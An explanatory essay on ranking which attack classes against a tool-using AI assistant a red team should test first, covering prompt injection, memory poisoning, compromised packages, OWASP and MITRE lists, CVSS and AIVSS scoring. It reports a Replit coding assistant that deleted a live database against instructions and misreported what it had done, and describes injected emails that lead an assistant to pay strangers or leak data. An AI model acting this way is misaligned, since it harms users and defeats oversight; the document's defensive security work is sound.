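# Deciding which threats to AI agents to test first

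## The choice and the terms it needs

Red teaming means attacking one's own system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Companies do this to AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email, code execution or payments to act over several steps. An agent is open to more kinds of attack than a team has time to test, so the team has to choose an order. That order determines which weaknesses the team finds before time runs out.

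Suppose a test team has 200 hours to attack a company assistant that reads email and web pages, remembers past sessions, installs add-on tools and can make payments. Almost every one of these abilities gives an attacker a way in. A stranger can send the assistant an email or publish a page it will visit. The assistant rereads what it stored in earlier sessions, including anything an attacker planted there. Add-ons run code written outside the company, and an attacker who gets in by any of these routes could use the payment function to steal money. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reported that four research teams had broken agents in four different ways within ten days that July, including by poisoning memory.

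To test a defence, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, engaged seven experts for a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about US$20,000. The experts attacked four models on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public test bed for agents. They used indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or email. Indirect prompt injection is a single attack class, meaning a group of attacks that share a way in and a kind of damage, and that a team can rank and test as one unit. Testing this one class took nearly three quarters of the 200 hours that the example team has for everything. At the same hourly rate, 200 hours would cost about $28,000.

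### What an agent is, and what a red team brings back

The US standards institute, NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). The scaffolding can have the same flaws as any other program, such as a login check that an attacker can bypass. The model adds weaknesses of its own, because it may follow instructions in text that it should only read.

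Tools also change who does the harm. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, notes that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, while an agent can cause it directly. If a forged invoice fools a chatbot, an employee still has to send the money, whereas the example assistant can send it alone. Agents also work with much less human oversight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so there may be nobody watching when an agent does something harmful.

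NIST's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Red-teaming mainly produces a set of findings. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between the red team, which demonstrates the weakness and argues for how much risk it poses, and the system's owner, who works with the team on a remedy. A finding on the example assistant might be a specific email that makes it pay a stranger, and the steps to repeat the attack.

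Red teams also measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks of a given kind that achieve their goal against a given agent. Large exercises can produce a lot of this data. In one public competition that NIST helped analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Successful attacks are also useful for training. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on hardening agents, describes how developers commonly run an automated attacker against a model, collect the hidden instructions that succeed and retrain the model on them.

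Flaws found in ordinary software often end up in a public catalogue. A CVE (from "Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures") is the catalogue number of one known flaw in one software product. The CVE Program's *Terminology* page says that each identifier references "a specific vulnerability". Flaws that developers can fix independently of each other should get separate numbers. The system does not exclude AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) forbid the organisations that assign numbers from deciding whether to assign one based only on the type of technology.

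Under the same rules, however, those organisations should not assign CVEs to flaws in products that were never publicly available. If the company built the example assistant for its own staff, a flaw in the assistant should get no CVE, however bad it is, though a flaw in the public mail library it uses can have one. The absence of CVEs for an in-house agent is therefore no evidence that the agent is safe.

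### Severity, likelihood and expected loss

Severity is how much damage a successful attack would do and how technically easy the attack would be, whether or not anyone tries it. Exploitation likelihood is the probability that attackers will use a weakness within a stated period. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and an extension called AIVSS raises that rating according to what an agent can do. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely an individual CVE is to be exploited in the next 30 days.

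People still confuse the two. The US National Vulnerability Database states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk," but many practitioners expect high CVSS scores to correlate with exploitation, according to the *EPSS* article on effort and coverage by the forecasting company Empirical Security.

Risk needs both. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, gives the standard definition as likelihood times impact. Expected loss puts that definition into money and splits the likelihood into two parts:

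*expected loss per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage of a success*

Here are three attack classes against the example assistant, with invented figures.

| Attack class | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Damage of one success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious add-on copies the company's files | 0.02 | 40% | $1,000,000 | $8,000 |
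| Hidden instructions in an email redirect a payment | 1 | 30% | $60,000 | $18,000 |
| Hidden instructions on a web page make the assistant send junk mail | 12 | 50% | $500 | $3,000 |

The add-on is the most severe threat and the junk mail the least, but the order reverses when they are ranked by likelihood. If attempts arrive at random, the chance of at least one in a year is about 2% for the add-on, 63% for the payment and practically 100% for the junk mail. The payment has the highest expected loss, followed by the add-on.

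The ranking is fragile, though. An attempt rate of 0.02 means one attempt in fifty years, and nobody knows such a figure well. If the rate were one in twenty years, the add-on's expected loss would rise to $20,000, putting it at the top of the list. The calculation also needs the number of attempts, because the probability of an attempt can't exceed 100% and would be about the same for twelve attempts a year as for twelve hundred.

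### Effort, efficiency and coverage

A score is useful if it ranks highly the flaws that attackers later exploit. Research on patching measures this with three quantities. Suppose the ordinary software around the assistant has 100 known flaws, and attackers exploit 5 of them. A rule such as "repair everything above a certain score" selects 20 flaws, including 4 of those 5.

- **Effort** is the share of all flaws that the rule selects: 20 of 100, or 20%.
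- **Efficiency** is the share of the selected flaws that attackers exploit: 4 of 20, also 20%. (That the two figures agree is an accident of the example.)
- **Coverage** is the share of the exploited flaws that the rule selects: 4 of 5, or 80%.

Picking 20 flaws at random would catch one exploited flaw on average, for an efficiency of 5% and a coverage of 20%, so the rule does four times as well as chance. Repairing all 100 flaws would raise coverage to 100%, but efficiency would still be 5%. High coverage alone is weak evidence that a rule is good, because anyone can reach it by repairing enough flaws. Empirical Security weighs a rule's coverage against the effort it requires.

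A fair comparison between two rules holds one quantity constant. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), a paper on EPSS, compares coverage at equal effort and then effort at equal coverage. If a second rule caught the same 4 flaws with only 8 selections, coverage would still be 80%, but effort would fall to 8% and efficiency would rise to 50%. The company would make 12 fewer repairs. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) instead measures effort as the number of flaws selected, which would be 20 for the first rule, and notes that efficiency and coverage are what statisticians call precision and recall.

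None of the three quantities measures damage. The one exploited flaw that the rule missed counts for a fifth of coverage whether the company loses a hundred dollars or its whole customer database. The quantities also depend on somebody noticing the exploitation. An attack that leaves no trace makes the rule look less useful than it was if the rule selected the exploited flaw, and more useful if the rule skipped it.

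### Why ranking tests differs from ranking patches

A patch list ranks known flaws in known products, usually with a repair available that removes each flaw. A test plan ranks classes of threat in which the team has not yet found any flaws. The example assistant may be vulnerable to poisoned memory in a dozen ways, or in none. Testing doesn't remove the flaws it finds, so a test's value depends on what it reveals and what the company can then fix.

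In decision theory, the value of information measures how much an observation would improve a decision. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), a paper on software that attacks systems automatically, defines it as the expected value of the best action after an observation, minus the expected value of the best action without it. An observation that could not change the decision has no value.

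For example, the 30% for the payment attack in the table can be read as the team's uncertainty about the assistant, with a 30% chance that every attempt would succeed, costing $60,000 a year, and a 70% chance that none would. Requiring a person to approve each payment would stop the attack and cost $25,000 a year in staff time. Without a test, the company does best to do nothing and accept an expected loss of $18,000 a year, because approval costs more. With a test that is always right, the company would pay for approval only if the test showed that the attack works. That has a 30% chance, so the expected cost is $7,500 a year. The test is worth the difference, $10,500 a year.

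An attack class can rank high as a danger but low as a priority for testing, because a test's value also depends on the price of the remedy and the accuracy of the test. If approval cost $5,000, the company should introduce it even without a test, so the same test would save only $3,500. If approval cost more than $60,000, the company would never buy it and the test would be worth nothing, though the expected loss in the table would still be $18,000. Real tests are also sometimes wrong. At the original price of $25,000, a test that finds the hole only half the time when there is one is worth $5,250, half as much as the perfect test.

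Fixes are also different for agents. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers can often close an ordinary security flaw with a small code change, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known remedy. They advise layers of defence around the model, and they would treat each such weakness as a class, with specific attacks as instances of it. For the assistant, these defences include approval steps, spending limits or the removal of an ability. One such measure can reduce the risk from several attack classes, which a patch for a single CVE seldom does.

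The number of attacks a test finds does not show how useful the test was. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, described an experiment from the *PIPETTE* paper with two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both attacked the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each tool's attacks and tested both versions against three new attacks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the version trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of 40 tasks and the version trained on RL-Hammer's in 11 of 40.

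The larger collection of successful attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the researchers' four set-ups, though the sample was only forty tasks, picked because simple attacks already worked there. The researchers suggest that a tool which finds a working trick keeps rewording it, so thousands of successes may amount to a few techniques. A human team can do the same. If the example team spends 60 hours collecting variants of one deceptive email, it will have a long report but will have learned little after the first day.

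Red teams have limited hours, and *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) treats red teaming as a problem of allocating them. To do that, a team must decide whether severity, likelihood or some combination of them determines which attack classes it tests first, and what evidence would justify that choice. Sinha and colleagues sensibly recommend "weighing the quantified risk and likelihood of exploitation", but they don't specify the weights. For ordinary software, researchers can check the weights by comparing old scores with the flaws that attackers later used. Most attack classes against the example assistant have no catalogue number and few recorded incidents, so its testers have to judge how much of the evidence from ordinary software applies to an agent.

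## Listing the attack classes to be ranked

The example team needs a list of attack classes before it can score anything. It can start from the lists of threats to AI agents that OWASP and MITRE maintain. These lists help a team notice dangers it would otherwise miss, but they are harder to use as rankings because their entries overlap and each list follows a different order.

### The published lists

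The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit community that writes free security guidance. In December 2025 it released the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP (2025) credited more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies in its press release. A board with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute and other organizations reviewed the list.

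OWASP's other list is part of AIVSS, the scoring system for agents. Version 0.8, from March 2026, describes ten "core risks" and scores an example of each. OWASP says the agentic Top 10 is largely based on these risks, and an appendix to AIVSS matches the two lists. The table shows the main match for each entry. Its middle column condenses the definitions that Sotiropoulos (2026), the Top 10's co-lead, gave in *Agentic Security*.

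| Top 10 entry | What happens | Main AIVSS match (position in AIVSS) |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text replaces the agent's goal with an attacker's | Goal and Instruction Manipulation (10) |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Tool Misuse (1) |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have | Access Control Violation (2) |
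| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent trusts an outside component that alters its behaviour | Supply Chain and Dependency Risk (8) |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code during a task | Tool Misuse (1) |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False stored information steers later behaviour | Memory and Context Manipulation (6) |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation (4) |
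| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | Cascading Failures (3) |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent too much | Identity Impersonation (5) |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Access Control Violation (2) |

The two remaining AIVSS risks, insecure interaction with critical systems (7) and untraceability (9), appear in the appendix only as secondary matches.

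MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, publishes a much longer catalogue, *ATLAS* (2026). Each entry is a technique, meaning a single step that an attacker might take. MITRE groups the techniques under 16 tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as getting into a system or stealing data. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. The columns of the ATLAS chart follow the order of an attack, from scouting to damage, so a technique's place in the chart doesn't show how dangerous it is.

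Companies help to write ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thanked 16 of them, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, for their part in a project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The same project added a filter by "technique maturity", which Cunningham and Dotter recommend for setting priorities. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

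- **Feasible**: the technique has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated**: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- **Realized**: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

For the example team, these labels are the most useful part of ATLAS because they separate what attackers have done from what researchers think they could do. But they are a rough guide to likelihood, since a technique that attackers have used once gets the same "Realized" label as one they use every day. The labels also don't measure damage. MITRE gives the top label to "Acquire Public AI Artifacts", which can mean downloading a public model or dataset. That may help an attacker prepare, but it doesn't harm the victim by itself.

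### Ways in, conditions and outcomes

The two OWASP lists mix three kinds of entry. Some are ways for an attacker to get in, such as goal hijacking through planted text or a poisoned add-on. Others are conditions that make an attack worse, such as excessive permissions or poor logging. The rest are outcomes, such as cascading failures and rogue agents.

A ranking needs to separate attacks from conditions and outcomes, because a condition or an outcome has no likelihood of its own. Untraceability, the ninth AIVSS risk, is a condition. OWASP's example, a programming error that leaves gaps in the logs of several agents, scores 8.3 out of 10. Yet missing logs do little harm until something else goes wrong and nobody can reconstruct it, so they make every attack on the list more damaging. Rogue agents are an outcome. AIVSS treats them as the result of failures in access control, traceability and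 goal enforcement, so it does not list them as a separate risk.

Because the list mixes the three kinds, one attack can count under several entries. To illustrate ASI09, Sotiropoulos describes a finance employee who approves a fraudulent supplier payment after an assistant, influenced by a poisoned memory entry, declares it safe. The example fits ASI06 equally well. If the attacker planted that entry through an email, the attack also involves the kind of text that defines ASI01.

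OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* links prompt injection to six of the ten agentic entries, as Help Net Security reported in *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. This count includes direct prompt injection, in which the attacker gives the agent instructions without hiding them in other material. The AIVSS appendix has even more overlap. It matches every entry in the Top 10 to one main AIVSS risk and two secondary ones, and access control violation appears beside five entries.

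If the example team scored all ten entries and added up the expected losses, it would count the same fraudulent payment several times. It might also test the same email under several headings and overestimate how much it had covered.

### Why goal hijacking is both first and last

Goal hijacking is first in OWASP's agentic Top 10, but its counterpart in OWASP's AIVSS, goal and instruction manipulation, is last. That looks like a sharp disagreement within OWASP about the best-known attack on agents.

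However, only the AIVSS list is presented as a ranking, with its risks "in descending order of expert-assessed severity". OWASP (2025) describes the agentic Top 10 as "the most critical security risks" and a "clear starting point", but does not say that the first risk is worse than the tenth. The launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, names an example incident for six of the entries but describes no vote or score that would explain their order. The example team should therefore not take the number ASI01 to mean that goal hijacking is the most dangerous threat.

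The AIVSS order is also doubtful because the example scores in the same document contradict it. So does the document's December 2025 survey, which asked contributors to rank the ten risks by severity.

| AIVSS risk | Place in the list | Example score (place by score) | Place in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Misuse | 1 | 9.9 (2) | Upper middle |
| Access Control Violation | 2 | 9.7 (joint 3) | First |
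| Cascading Failures | 3 | 9.4 (5) | Near the bottom |
| Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation | 4 | 10.0 (1) | Upper middle |
| Supply Chain and Dependency Risk | 8 | 9.7 (joint 3) | Middle |
| Goal and Instruction Manipulation | 10 | 7.1 (10) | Top three |

Goal manipulation is last in both the list and the scoring, yet the surveyed experts placed it among the three most severe risks. Cascading failures are third in the list but near the bottom of the survey. The survey also gives little support to any exact order, since the average ratings of the ten risks differed by no more than 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes the narrow spread as a sign that the risks are closely connected. It could equally mean that the experts disagreed, because strong disagreement also pulls averages towards the middle.

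Goal manipulation has a low score because OWASP scored a mild example, in which an attacker gradually steers an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. This assistant uses no outside tools, so the attacker can't make it send or delete anything. In Sotiropoulos's far more harmful example for ASI01, an email with hidden instructions makes a workplace assistant send earlier messages and attachments to an outsider, without the victim clicking on anything. OWASP places both examples in the same category in its appendix.

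AIVSS also counts some of the worst injection attacks under other entries. In its example of tool misuse, an attacker feeds malicious instructions to an agent, which then uses its code tools to infect internal systems. That attack scores 9.9 under tool misuse, although it starts with manipulated instructions. Much of the damage from injected instructions is therefore counted under tool misuse, the first entry in AIVSS, and the last entry is left with a case that does little damage.

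The two lists also have different purposes. OWASP explains in the appendix that the Top 10 emphasises attackers' techniques and ways of failing, while AIVSS describes a system's weaknesses in a form that suits scoring. A list of techniques might reasonably begin with the one that enables many others, even if its typical damage is small. That may be why goal hijacking leads the agentic list, though the launch material does not confirm it. OWASP's separate 2026 list for language-model applications similarly puts prompt injection first, despite limited incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

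### How the size of a class changes its rank

How a class is defined can determine its rank. If OWASP had put both injection examples into one class and scored it by its worst case, the class would have received 9.9, and injected instructions would have moved from last place to second without any change in the attackers or agents.

Expected loss has the same weakness. In the earlier table, the payment attack came first at $18,000 a year, ahead of the malicious add-on at $8,000. Suppose a tester splits the payment attack into three classes, with instructions in the body of an email, in an attachment or in a calendar invitation, and each accounts for a third of the attempts. Each class then has an expected loss of $6,000 a year, so the add-on moves to first place even though the payment attack's total expected loss is still $18,000.

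Ranking by damage alone causes a different problem. A successful payment fraud costs $60,000 whichever part of the email contained the instructions, so all three new classes keep that figure. They rank second, third and fourth, behind the add-on, and a team with time to test only four classes never tests the junk mail.

If a team gives every class equal hours, splitting a class also changes how the team spends its time. With three classes and 200 hours, the payment attack gets about 67 hours. Splitting it into three makes five classes of 40 hours each, so the payment attack gets 120 hours in total.

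No level of detail is correct for every purpose. ATLAS lists memory poisoning as one form of a broader technique, "AI Agent Context Poisoning", while the agentic Top 10 gives memory and context a single entry. For a ranking, it matters that all the classes have a comparable scope and that the team fixes them before estimating anything. Otherwise a tester can get more time for a favourite attack by changing the list.

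### Five rows for the example assistant

To be ranked, each entry in the list needs to state how the attacker gets in, which of the agent's capabilities the attack reaches and what damage follows. "Prompt injection" is too vague to score, because the damage could range from a wrong answer to an empty bank account. "Hidden instructions in an email make the assistant pay a stranger" is specific enough for someone to estimate how often attackers would try it, how often it would work and how much money would be lost.

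Two attacks belong in separate rows if the team would have to test them differently or the company would fix them differently. Instructions in the body of an email and instructions in an attachment can usually share a row. Conditions such as spending limits and good logs don't get their own rows, but they change the estimates. A spending limit reduces the damage from a fraudulent payment, and good logs help the company stop a leak sooner.

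By this rule, the example assistant gets five rows:

| Row | Way in | Capability reached | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | An email or web page that the assistant reads | Payments | Money goes to a stranger |
| Flawed tool server | A programming error in an honestly made add-on | Running commands on the company's computer | An attacker takes over the computer and steals its passwords |
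| Poisoned memory | A false note that the assistant saves and trusts later | Sending email | Confidential messages go to an outsider for weeks |
| Compromised software package | Malicious code in an add-on or update | Reading files with the assistant's permissions | An attacker copies the company's files |
| The assistant's own destructive mistake | An ordinary task, with no attacker | Deleting email | The company permanently loses customer orders |

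The team can now use the published lists again to check for gaps. ASI07 and ASI08 mostly concern groups of agents, and the example assistant works alone, so the team can leave them out until that changes. Excessive permissions (ASI03) affect all five rows. Misplaced trust (ASI09) matters wherever the company relies on an employee to approve what the assistant does. The junk mail from the earlier table gets in the same way as the attack in the first row, so the team can treat it as a minor variant.

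The **injected instructions** row covers attacks that take effect in the same session in which the assistant reads the text. Attackers can use such text to misuse capabilities other than payments, so the team should choose the most harmful realistic result and write it down. If the team later finds that email leaks are about as harmful and need a different remedy, it can add a row for them and re-estimate both.

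**Flawed tool server.** A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Even an honest maker can leave a security hole in one. Help Net Security mentions CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in widely used MCP software that let attackers run their own commands and had a CVSS rating of 9.6. This row is the closest to ordinary software security. Flaws in public tool servers can get CVE numbers, which makes the usual scores and forecasts easier to apply than in the other rows.

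**Poisoned memory.** The attacker may use the same kind of email as in the first row, but the harm comes in a later session. In an attack on Google's Gemini that Sotiropoulos describes, crafted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and influenced its answers weeks later. A test that ends after one session would miss this. The remedy also differs, because the company has to check what the assistant stores and remove false entries. An insider can also plant false entries directly, as in the AIVSS example for this risk, where a disgruntled employee corrupts the database that an agent consults. The same checks on stored information would address both routes, so they can share a row.

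**Compromised software package.** In this row the outside code is malicious, either because its publisher is dishonest or because an attacker has taken over the publisher's account. In March 2026 an attack program published two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. Users downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in the three hours those versions were available, according to Help Net Security. The tool server postmark-mcp also belongs in this row, because its publisher released fifteen clean versions and then added a line that secretly sent data out. Testing a clean version for programming errors would not have revealed the later change, so a company using the server would have needed to inspect each update before accepting it.

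**The assistant's own destructive mistake.** In 2025, with no attacker involved, a Replit coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing. It also invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. OWASP uses the case as its example of a rogue agent (ASI10), but AIVSS also places some accidents under tool misuse. In one of its examples, an agent told to clear temporary files deletes the whole disk, either because it misunderstood the order or because an attacker manipulated it.

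The ranking should list the accident and the attack separately because the team estimates their frequency from different evidence. Exploitation likelihood has no meaning without an attacker, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, has no label for an honest mistake. The team can still calculate the accident's expected loss by replacing attempts per year with risky tasks per year, and the chance of success with the chance that such a task goes wrong. Suppose the assistant tidies mailboxes 2,000 times a year, makes a destructive mistake once in every 10,000 cleanups, and each mistake causes $20,000 of damage. The expected loss is $4,000 a year, which the team can compare with the other rows.

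Testing this row means giving the assistant many ordinary tasks, some of them ambiguous, and watching what it deletes. The remedies overlap with those for attacks. According to Help Net Security, OWASP argues that an attacker using prompt injection would exploit the same permissions that allowed the Replit accident. If the assistant can't permanently delete email, neither a misunderstanding nor a hidden instruction can make it do so.

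## Scoring attack classes by severity

Now that the example team has fixed its five rows, it can rate how bad each attack would be. For ordinary software, security teams usually do this with CVSS, which the industry body FIRST maintains. AIVSS starts with the CVSS score and adjusts it for agents.

### What goes into a CVSS score

A rater answers multiple-choice questions about a flaw, and a calculator turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10. Version 4.0, which AIVSS requires, has eleven questions in three groups:

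- Five concern the ease of attack: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, whether it depends on special conditions, what access rights it requires, and whether another person has to do something for it to work.
- Three concern damage to the flawed system itself, through leaked data, unauthorised changes or loss of service.
- Three concern the same kinds of damage to connected systems.

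The last group matters a lot for agents because an attacker who controls the example assistant can also reach the mailbox and the bank account. OWASP advises raters to count every system the agent can reach through its tools.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, gives a base score of 8.3 to an attack much like the one in the first row of the team's list. The attacker plants text, for instance in a shop's catalogue, that leads the agent to draw up a payment authorisation the user didn't intend. The attack works over the internet, is simple, needs no access rights and requires only passive involvement from the user. It causes serious unauthorised changes in the agent's system and in connected ones, but doesn't leak data or interrupt service.

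How the answers become a number depends on the version. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, describe version 3.1 as the most widely accepted. Its score adds an impact part to an ease-of-attack part, which is a product:

*ease of attack = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction*

Each answer has a fixed weight. *From Description to Score* (2025) lists the attack vector weights as 0.85 for an attack over a network and 0.20 for one that needs physical access. Version 4.0 replaces the weighted formula with scores that experts assigned to groups of answer combinations. The calculator lowers a group's score for milder cases within it.

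In both versions, the score is based on expert judgement about how bad a combination looks, not on recorded losses. NIST (2022) evaluated the version 3 equation by testing how well it matched the opinion of the people who maintain CVSS.

CVSS scores up to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical. Raters can also fill in optional metrics that adjust the score for how important the system is to its owner or whether attackers already have a working exploit. Published scores seldom include these adjustments, so they usually don't reflect whether attackers are using the flaw. *AEAS* (2025), a paper on assessing exploits automatically, considers this gap critical for setting priorities.

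### How far raters agree

FIRST intends a flaw's CVSS score to be the same no matter who assigns it. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* by asking 196 CVSS users to rate four flaws each. The raters disagreed even about very common types of flaw. They differed most clearly on where the attacker has to be, whether another person must take part, and whether the effects extend beyond the flawed component, which CVSS called "scope". Version 4.0 has since replaced scope with separate questions about connected systems.

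Nine months later, 59 of the raters scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed their severity rating for at least one flaw. Each person rated several flaws, so if every rating was equally likely to change, a change in about a quarter of the ratings would be enough to produce that figure. That is still a lot of change, since the flaws themselves were the same.

Using more experienced raters would not make CVSS scoring consistent, because Wunder and colleagues found that errors had more to do with ambiguous questions than with a rater's experience or knowledge of the CVSS documents. In their study, 85% of participants called CVSS inconsistent, though 80% still found it useful.

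Raters will probably disagree even more when they score attacks on agents. In a preliminary survey for the same study, experienced raters said that several answers depend on how an organisation has installed the software. An attack class leaves even more details unspecified than a flaw in a known product does. OWASP's example of memory poisoning has a base score of 5.8, partly because the attacker is an insider with extensive access rights. A stranger who plants the same false note by email needs no access rights, so the score would be higher. The example team put both routes in one row, so it has to choose one when it scores the row.

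OWASP's own answer to one of the questions that divided the raters is doubtful. The question, from CVSS, is whether a person other than the attacker has to take part. In its example of goal manipulation, OWASP answers that active participation is necessary because the attacker must hold a conversation with the agent, but under the CVSS definition the attacker's own typing doesn't count. The answer makes the attack look harder than it is, and this example has the lowest base score of the ten in AIVSS, at 2.1.

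Having two people score every row separately and then compare their answers question by question is a sensible precaution. Users told Wunder and colleagues that an assessment takes about five minutes on average. At that pace, two people could score five rows in less than an hour of combined work, a small addition to 200 hours of testing.

### The AIVSS formula

OWASP argues that the same flaw is more dangerous in an agent than in passive software. A database flaw in a reporting tool might expose some records, while an agent with the same flaw could read the records, work out what they mean and email them to a competitor. Version 0.8 of AIVSS turns this idea into a formula:

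*AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factor sum / 10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor*

The term 10 − CVSS is the gap between the base score and the maximum. The factor sum determines how much of that gap the agent's abilities fill. It adds up ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column below shows plausible values for the example assistant.

| Factor | The agent gets 1.0 if it... | Example assistant |
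|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | has broad and powerful tools | 1.0 |
| Language | plans and uses tools directly from plain-language prompts | 1.0 |
| Context | acts by itself on many signals from its surroundings | 1.0 |
| Non-determinism | behaves variably, with weak guardrails | 0.5 |
| Opacity | leaves no way to trace why it acted | 0.5 |
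| Persistence | keeps memories from one session to the next | 1.0 |
| Identity | can take on other roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | works in complex arrangements with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | can alter its tools or write and run code | 1.0 |
| **Factor sum** | | **7.0** |

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the weakness, 0.97 if there is only a proof of concept (a working demonstration), and 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP recommends a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1.00 unless the rater has reason to choose other values.

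Suppose an attack on the assistant has a base score of 8.0. With a proof of concept and no defences, the calculation is 8.0 + 2.0 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 9.358, which rounds to 9.4. The table compares this with an attack that has a base score of 2.0.

| Situation | Base score 8.0 | Base score 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using it | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Proof of concept only | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| No reported exploit | 8.7 | 4.8 |
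| Proof of concept, partial defences | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Proof of concept, strong defences | 6.3 | 5.0 |

Evidence of real attacks adds little to a score that starts high. The first attack's score rises by only 0.7 points between "no reported exploit" and "attackers are using it", because the multiplier applies only to the uplift and a base score of 8.0 leaves little room for one. The same evidence adds 2.8 points to the second attack's score and raises it from Medium to High. But going from a proof of concept to real attacks adds at most 0.3 points before rounding, whatever the base score.

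Defences have a much larger effect, lowering the first attack's score from 9.4 to 6.3. But OWASP allows the lowest mitigation factor only for validated defences, and the example team has not tested anything yet. The team should use 1.00 for every row, so the factor can't help it decide what to test first.

The limit of 0.67 is also a guess. OWASP calls it a "provisional anchor", chose it by consensus, and plans to revise it when organisations report how well their defences work. The argument for a limit is that agents behave unpredictably, so no defence can remove all the risk. That is true of filters that try to recognise malicious text. The argument is less convincing for measures like removing the payment function, which would stop fraudulent payments completely but could lower the score by only a third.

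### Ranking attacks on a single agent

The factors are better suited to comparing agents than to ranking attacks on one agent. If the example team gives every row a factor sum of 7 and assumes a proof of concept for each, the formula shrinks to:

*AIVSS = 6.79 + 0.321 × CVSS*

The rows then keep the same order as under CVSS, but the gaps between them shrink to about a third of their size. Any attack with a base score of 0.5 or more is rated at least High, and any with 6.8 or more is rated Critical.

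The order can change only if the team scores the factors separately for each attack. OWASP does this in its examples, although its scoring guide describes what the agent can do in general. A malicious software library, for instance, gets 0 for language because the attack doesn't depend on it, even if the agent takes instructions in plain English.

This leaves plenty of room for disagreement. *Beyond the Mandate* sets its own rules for two of the factors, and counts non-determinism only where a decision by the language model helps the attack succeed. OWASP gives the malicious library a full 1.0 for non-determinism because its hidden code might activate at random. In an earlier version of AIVSS, OWASP gave a very similar attack 0 for non-determinism, identity and multi-agent interaction. The malicious library now scores 1.0 on all three.

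### Why evidence of attacks counts for so little

OWASP gives two reasons for treating a proof of concept almost like a real attack. Many attacks on agents consist of ordinary sentences, so a criminal can copy a published one without any programming. Attackers can also use AI to turn a demonstration, or just a description of a flaw, into a working attack. OWASP concludes that the usual delay between publication and attack has collapsed.

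These are good reasons to think that attackers could act quickly, but they don't show that attackers will, because an attacker also needs a motive. Telling the example assistant by email to pay a stranger is no easier than telling it to delete customer orders. Both attacks would get a multiplier of 0.97, but only the first makes the sender money, so a thief has little reason to try the second.

Something similar happens with ordinary software. Hellsten and colleagues note that flaws in power substation equipment have very low EPSS scores, because criminals would struggle to make money from them. They also cite an earlier study that found no clear correlation between CVSS severity and forecast exploitation. As noted earlier, there are also few recorded incidents of prompt injection, even though injections are easy to write, but some attacks surely go unnoticed.

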